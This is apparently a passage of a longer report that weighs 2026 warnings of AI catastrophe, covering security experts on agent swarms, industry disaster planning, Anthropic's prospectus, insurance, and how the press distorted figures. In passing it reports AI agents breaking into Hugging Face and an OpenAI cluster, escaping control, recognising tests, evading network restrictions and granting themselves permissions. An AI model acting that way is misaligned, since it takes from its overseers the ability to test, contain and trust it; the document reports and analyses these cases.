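Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, collected replies from computer security professionals. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they could happen. In terms of a scenario model, Amodei had given the trigger and the loss but none of the steps between them.

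One difficulty, according to Numa Dhamani of iVerify, is that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so one method of attack won't work on all of it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost. An ordinary botnet is cheap because the hijacked devices do the work, but AI agents need a model and powerful computers to run it on. The provider of a commercial model can cut the attackers off, and attackers who use a free model have to pay for the computing.

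Lee makes a good argument but assumes that agents can't steal computing power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also got into one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a swarm that did the same might do a lot of damage before anyone switched off the machines.

Other specialists sided with Amodei. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. That is plausible, since NotPetya, which used no AI, cost more than $10 billion after hackers altered a single accounting program. But "many billions" could be a tenth or a hundredth of Amodei's sum. The sceptics mostly rejected the idea that the whole internet could be taken over, but did not rule out a very large loss through shared software.

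All these specialists work for organisations that sell security products or training and benefit when customers fear an attack. Notch's scepticism goes against that interest, although a security company also wants customers to believe that it understands the threat.

#### Planning for the aftermath

On 9 October Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026) reprints the article. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that would cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises don't treat such scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

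The article doesn't estimate deaths or financial losses, so the event could be anything from an afternoon without online banking to a month without electricity. Most of its sources are anonymous, so readers won't be able to tell later whose forecasts were right. The sources may still know something that outsiders don't, because AI companies work with new models for weeks before the public sees them (Axios, *The AI twilight zone*, 2026).

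The planning was mainly political. Executives were briefing members of Congress because they expected a disaster to lead to new laws and wanted to influence what those laws said. That gives the executives a reason to describe the disaster in a way that makes their preferred laws look like the solution.

When a forecast leaves "major event" undefined, it is also easy to find an event afterwards that seems to fit. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft Outlook had an outage, flights stopped across the United States, and customers of several large banks had trouble with online services. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on television that AI might be responsible, relaying the theory of an unnamed contact in the technology industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark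 Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary causes: a router installation for the flights, a network-capacity problem at Microsoft and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase. Someone who believed Mullin's contact could say that the forecast in Axios had come true within six weeks.

### What Anthropic told its investors

According to Mint, 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 share-sale prospectus covered risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer. Anthropic warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

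Lawyers have good reason to include such a sentence, because an American company that sells shares to the public has to disclose the risks to its business, and investors who lose money can sue over a risk it left out. Adding one more risk takes almost no effort. The same pages also cover the loss of key staff and local opposition to data centres. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, notes that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The length of the list therefore isn't evidence that any item on it is likely.

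But companies also face legal pressure to say less. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. If a disaster happened, the victims' lawyers could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic had known of the danger, so a company that considered the danger imaginary would be unwise to include it. According to *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, few if any companies had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction.

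Readers of Anthropic's prospectus disagree about whether the company overstated the danger. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was no ordinary technology risk, because the company was asking investors to fund a race in which AI's abilities could outpace its safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long warned about AI in his newsletter, thezvi, thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with controlling models as routine.

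The specific admissions are more informative than the general warnings. Anthropic conceded that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits what the tests can show. Bloomberg Law quotes a passage about models getting round network restrictions and "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Anthropic also said that models could pass on hard-to-detect flaws to those they help to build. An estimator can use these statements to judge how likely a trial is to reveal a fault before release. If that chance falls from 90% to 50%, the expected number of victims in the earlier example of a staged release rises almost fivefold.

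#### Insurance

Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage, along with a warning that Anthropic may be unable to buy some coverage at a reasonable price, or at all. This is consistent with what insurers report about policy limits. But Anthropic gave no amount, so its statement could describe a loss of $100 billion or $10 trillion.

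Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company could pay an uninsured claim of $100 billion from these funds, but not one of $300 billion. It had also agreed to spend about $895 billion on computing and other purchases, with almost $70 billion of that due within a year.

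The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range it had announced, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November. Investors could have believed the warnings and still bought. If a share has a 10% chance of becoming worthless and a 90% chance of being worth $120, its expected value is $108, well above $83. Shareholders can lose only what they paid, and the price leaves out any harm to other people beyond what the company would have to pay for.

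### An ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while institutions adapted. They argue that a single failure is unlikely to be catastrophic because organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they recommend improving existing defences.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by Epic, an American supplier of health records software. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that at their own hospital the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and gave many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor see such failures as a reason for slow adoption in medicine. In this case outsiders found the fault and Epic later revised the program, but hundreds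 of hospitals had adopted it before the researchers published their test. Nobody has counted the patients at other hospitals who received treatment too late because of it.

The history of self-driving cars also supports this view. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. Regulators could act because there was an obvious accident, one victim and one company to blame. If a model gave slightly wrong doses at a thousand clinics, regulators would have none of these.

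Some insurers and brokers also see AI as ordinary. According to Digi24's summary of a CNBC report, Jaymin Kim of the broker Marsh regards it as a technology through which familiar kinds of damage can happen, not as a separate kind of risk. Vikram Desai of the consultancy Accenture compares AI with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers gradually moved cyber losses from general policies to separate ones. Brokers earn money by arranging policies and consultants by advising on them, so both can do business under either view. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a stake in their thesis, since they named their newsletter after it.

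### Harm already under way

Critics of the AI industry often object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that campaigns against harmful uses of algorithms, makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. It argues that other industries answer complaints by asking for more evidence of harm, while AI executives point to a future threat. Even the nuclear industry did not try that, it says, because it always minimised its risks. In September 2026, Ara's *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* similarly contrasted the apocalypse that people were debating with a "low-intensity" one that had already begun.

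AI companies have a plausible commercial motive for warning about AI. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains that describing AI as powerful and dangerous supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps them raise money but frightens customers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He said that many executives are more frightened in private than they admit to the press. His account is evidence about the people he knew, and their fear could be real and still benefit their companies.

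Campaign groups that work on present harm also compete for the same politicians' time with those that work on extinction. Both think about how to present their concerns. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a San Francisco Bay Area gathering where a panel discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe.

#### Testing the claim of distraction

It is easier to test whether companies distract people from AI's present harms than whether they intend to. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested for such distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants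 to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a person has a fixed amount of worry, so one fear replaces another.

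The experiments don't show whether warnings about extinction distract institutions from other AI harms, because they measured people's opinions soon after they had read some headlines. A parliament has limited time to debate AI, so an hour spent on extinction can't be spent on biased hiring software, however worried its members are about both. To test whether institutions get distracted, researchers would have to compare how legislators, newspapers and funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings.

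Whether AI's present harm is larger than the expected harm from a catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe is. According to Digi24, Alissa Lugo, an analyst at the research company Gartner, thinks the number of cases worldwide in which AI played some part in a death could pass 2,000 by the end of 2026. Some of those people would have died anyway. But if AI did cause 2,000 deaths a year, a catastrophe that kills a million people would have the same expected number of deaths at a probability of 0.2% a year. Someone who thinks the probability is 2% will see present deaths as the smaller problem, while someone who thinks it is 0.002% will see the catastrophe as a distraction.

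### How numbers change in retelling

Most people who read about the MIT Delphi study read a press report, and the reports gave different definitions of the catastrophe that the experts were judging:

| | The study | IDM | NDTV Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million | More than 1 million | "Mass casualties" |
| Money | More than $100 billion | More than $100 billion | More than $100 billion |
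| Other damage | Civilisation-scale damage to something without a price, such as democracy or privacy | Civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Not mentioned |
| Assumption behind the main figures | No new measures against AI risks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Results if governments and companies act | Lower for every risk | Reported | Not reported |

A reader of NDTV Profit might take "mass casualties" to mean a disaster with 200 deaths and conclude that experts give it a 21.5% chance. The study's threshold is 5,000 times that number. IDM's definition is close to the original, but its readers could still wrongly picture a sudden disaster. Of the five risks that stay above 10% even with new measures, one is environmental harm and another is inequality and unemployment. Either could cause more than $100 billion in harm without a sudden disaster.

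Amodei's warning changed too. He said "6–12 months", but Franzen's opening paragraph gave only the near end of that range ("within half a year") and Adnkronos gave only the far end ("within a year").

Other outlets made some parts of the Axios report on planning for a catastrophe milder and others more alarming. Axios wrote that many leading AI researchers and executives thought a major incident inevitable, while NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* said some of them considered it "a serious possibility". Axios also described a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from South Korean bank customers. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* said "rogue AI agents" had reportedly hit two banks, which turns an alleged crime by a person into an accident. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What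 Happens* put Amodei's "hundreds of billions" in its headline beside the companies' planning, although the executives in the Axios report had named no sum.

An incident database that relied on such articles could record the South Korean theft as either misuse or a malfunction, depending on which article its staff had read.

### Opinion polls

Opinion polls show that many Americans distrust AI, but they provide little information about which failures people expect. In a poll of 1,000 voters for NBC News, reported by Axios in March 2026, 26% viewed AI positively. Some of the others may have been neutral or had no opinion.

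The National Law Review cites two more poll results in an article about the rogue agents of summer 2026. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 67% of respondents believed AI would have consequences that people ultimately can't control, and Pew Research found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. The article paraphrases both results without giving the questions, and the exact wording affects how to interpret them. "Consequences that people ultimately can't control" could mean extinction, lost jobs or a flood of fake videos, so respondents who agreed may have had very different harms in mind.

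Pew published a figure of 59% in April 2025, from a survey it ran in August 2024. If the lawyers were quoting that survey, it can't show how the public reacted to agents that escaped two years later.

The public mood also affects which warnings spread. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, and Fortune (2026) argues that his warning had to succeed on its merits because there was no wider backlash against AI to help it spread. By the time Coxon resigned, many Americans were already angry about data centres. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how Coxon's post introduced millions of people to estimates that researchers had been discussing for years.
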